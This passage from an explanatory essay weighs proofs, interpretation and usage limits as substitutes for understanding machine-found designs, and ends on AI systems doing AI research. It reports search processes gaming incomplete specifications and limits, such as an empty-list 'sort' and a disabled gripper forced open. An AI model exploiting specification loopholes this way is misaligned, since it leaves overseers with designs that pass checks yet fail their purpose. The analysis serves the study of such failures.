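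When a computer checks a proof, it confirms only the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that this statement means what the manuscript claims. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, which could make a careless formal statement true for a reason unrelated to the intended theorem. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so people have far less to understand.

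For programs, too, a proof can show that a design meets its specification, but it can't show what the specification left out. A complete specification for sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. An engineer who wrote down only the first requirement could obtain a valid proof that GenProg's program is correct, because the program returns an empty list, which is always in order.

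Most designs have no specification as complete as the one for sorting. There are several reasons:

- Some goals depend on concepts that nobody can define formally. Nobody has written a rule that says exactly which arrangements of coloured dots show a cat, which is why people train networks to recognise them.
- Some depend on the physical world, so a proof has to use a model of it. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for arrangements of carbon atoms with low energy, using a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. A proof that this arrangement had the lowest energy in the model would have been valid and useless.
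- Some requirements emerge only when people see a design that violates them, like the limit on thermal noise in the gravitational-wave detectors.

Engineers can sometimes use an older design as the specification for a new one. With FlashAttention, for example, the new code only had to give the same results as the old. This works for making a trusted program faster, but not for a task that no trusted program can do. Engineers can also prove a narrow property of a design without specifying the rest of its behavior, for instance that a robot arm's controller never requests more than a certain force. Such a proof may rule out the worst accident, but it doesn't show that the arm does its job.

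### Later explanations and limits on use

Post-hoc interpretation, which leaves the search unrestricted, worked well for the gravitational-wave detectors. It partly worked for Thompson's tone discriminator, where engineers learned something about how the circuit could fail even from an incomplete explanation. Flint considers it the harder route, because people can't shape the design to make it simple to explain. He notes that by 2020, years of work on image classifiers had identified only small pieces of the networks. Ecoffet and colleagues add that most such methods suit particular kinds of network and need manual work. These methods could become useless if a search invented a new kind of network, so the researchers hope for methods that work automatically on unfamiliar designs. Until such methods exist, someone who starts an unrestricted search can't be sure that anyone will be able to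 explain its result.

Limits on how a design is used are meant to make its faults harmless. For some tasks, a short program can check every answer. An unreadable sorting program is safe to use if ten readable lines of code check that its output is in order and contains the right numbers, and run an ordinary sorting program if the check fails. Users then need to understand only the checker and the backup. This works only when answers are easier to check than to find and there is time to run the backup. The output of a program that steers a car can't be checked so easily before the car moves.

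People can also overestimate how much a limit restricts a design. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm only to push a box around. The search found movements that struck the box with the gripper at an angle that forced the fingers open and left them holding the box. In another case, the main motor of a simulated arm wasn't working, and the evolved controller swung the elbow so hard that the whole robot turned. A limit is more reliable if it restricts the outcome, like a fence around the robot, than if it removes one of the known ways to reach it.

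Each of these alternatives can replace understanding only in some cases. Proof is the strongest where a complete specification exists, tests are good enough where conditions are stable and failures are tolerable, and limits work where a simple mechanism can block the worst outcomes. The case for requiring understanding is strongest for designs that meet none of these conditions, such as a controller that acts quickly and irreversibly in situations its designers can't list.

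### AI systems that do AI research

This dispute is becoming more urgent as AI systems do more of AI research. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development estimates that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the estimates. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May. At OpenAI, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed still needed human intervention, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026). As the machines' part of the work gets faster, people spend a larger share of the total time understanding the results, which strengthens the argument from competition.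 But a fault that nobody understands in one system could also affect the systems it helps to build, which strengthens Flint's argument. His proposal to automate design looks more practical than it did in 2020, because the models that write the code can also write explanations and formal proofs. People would still have to read the specifications and test whether the explanations are accurate.
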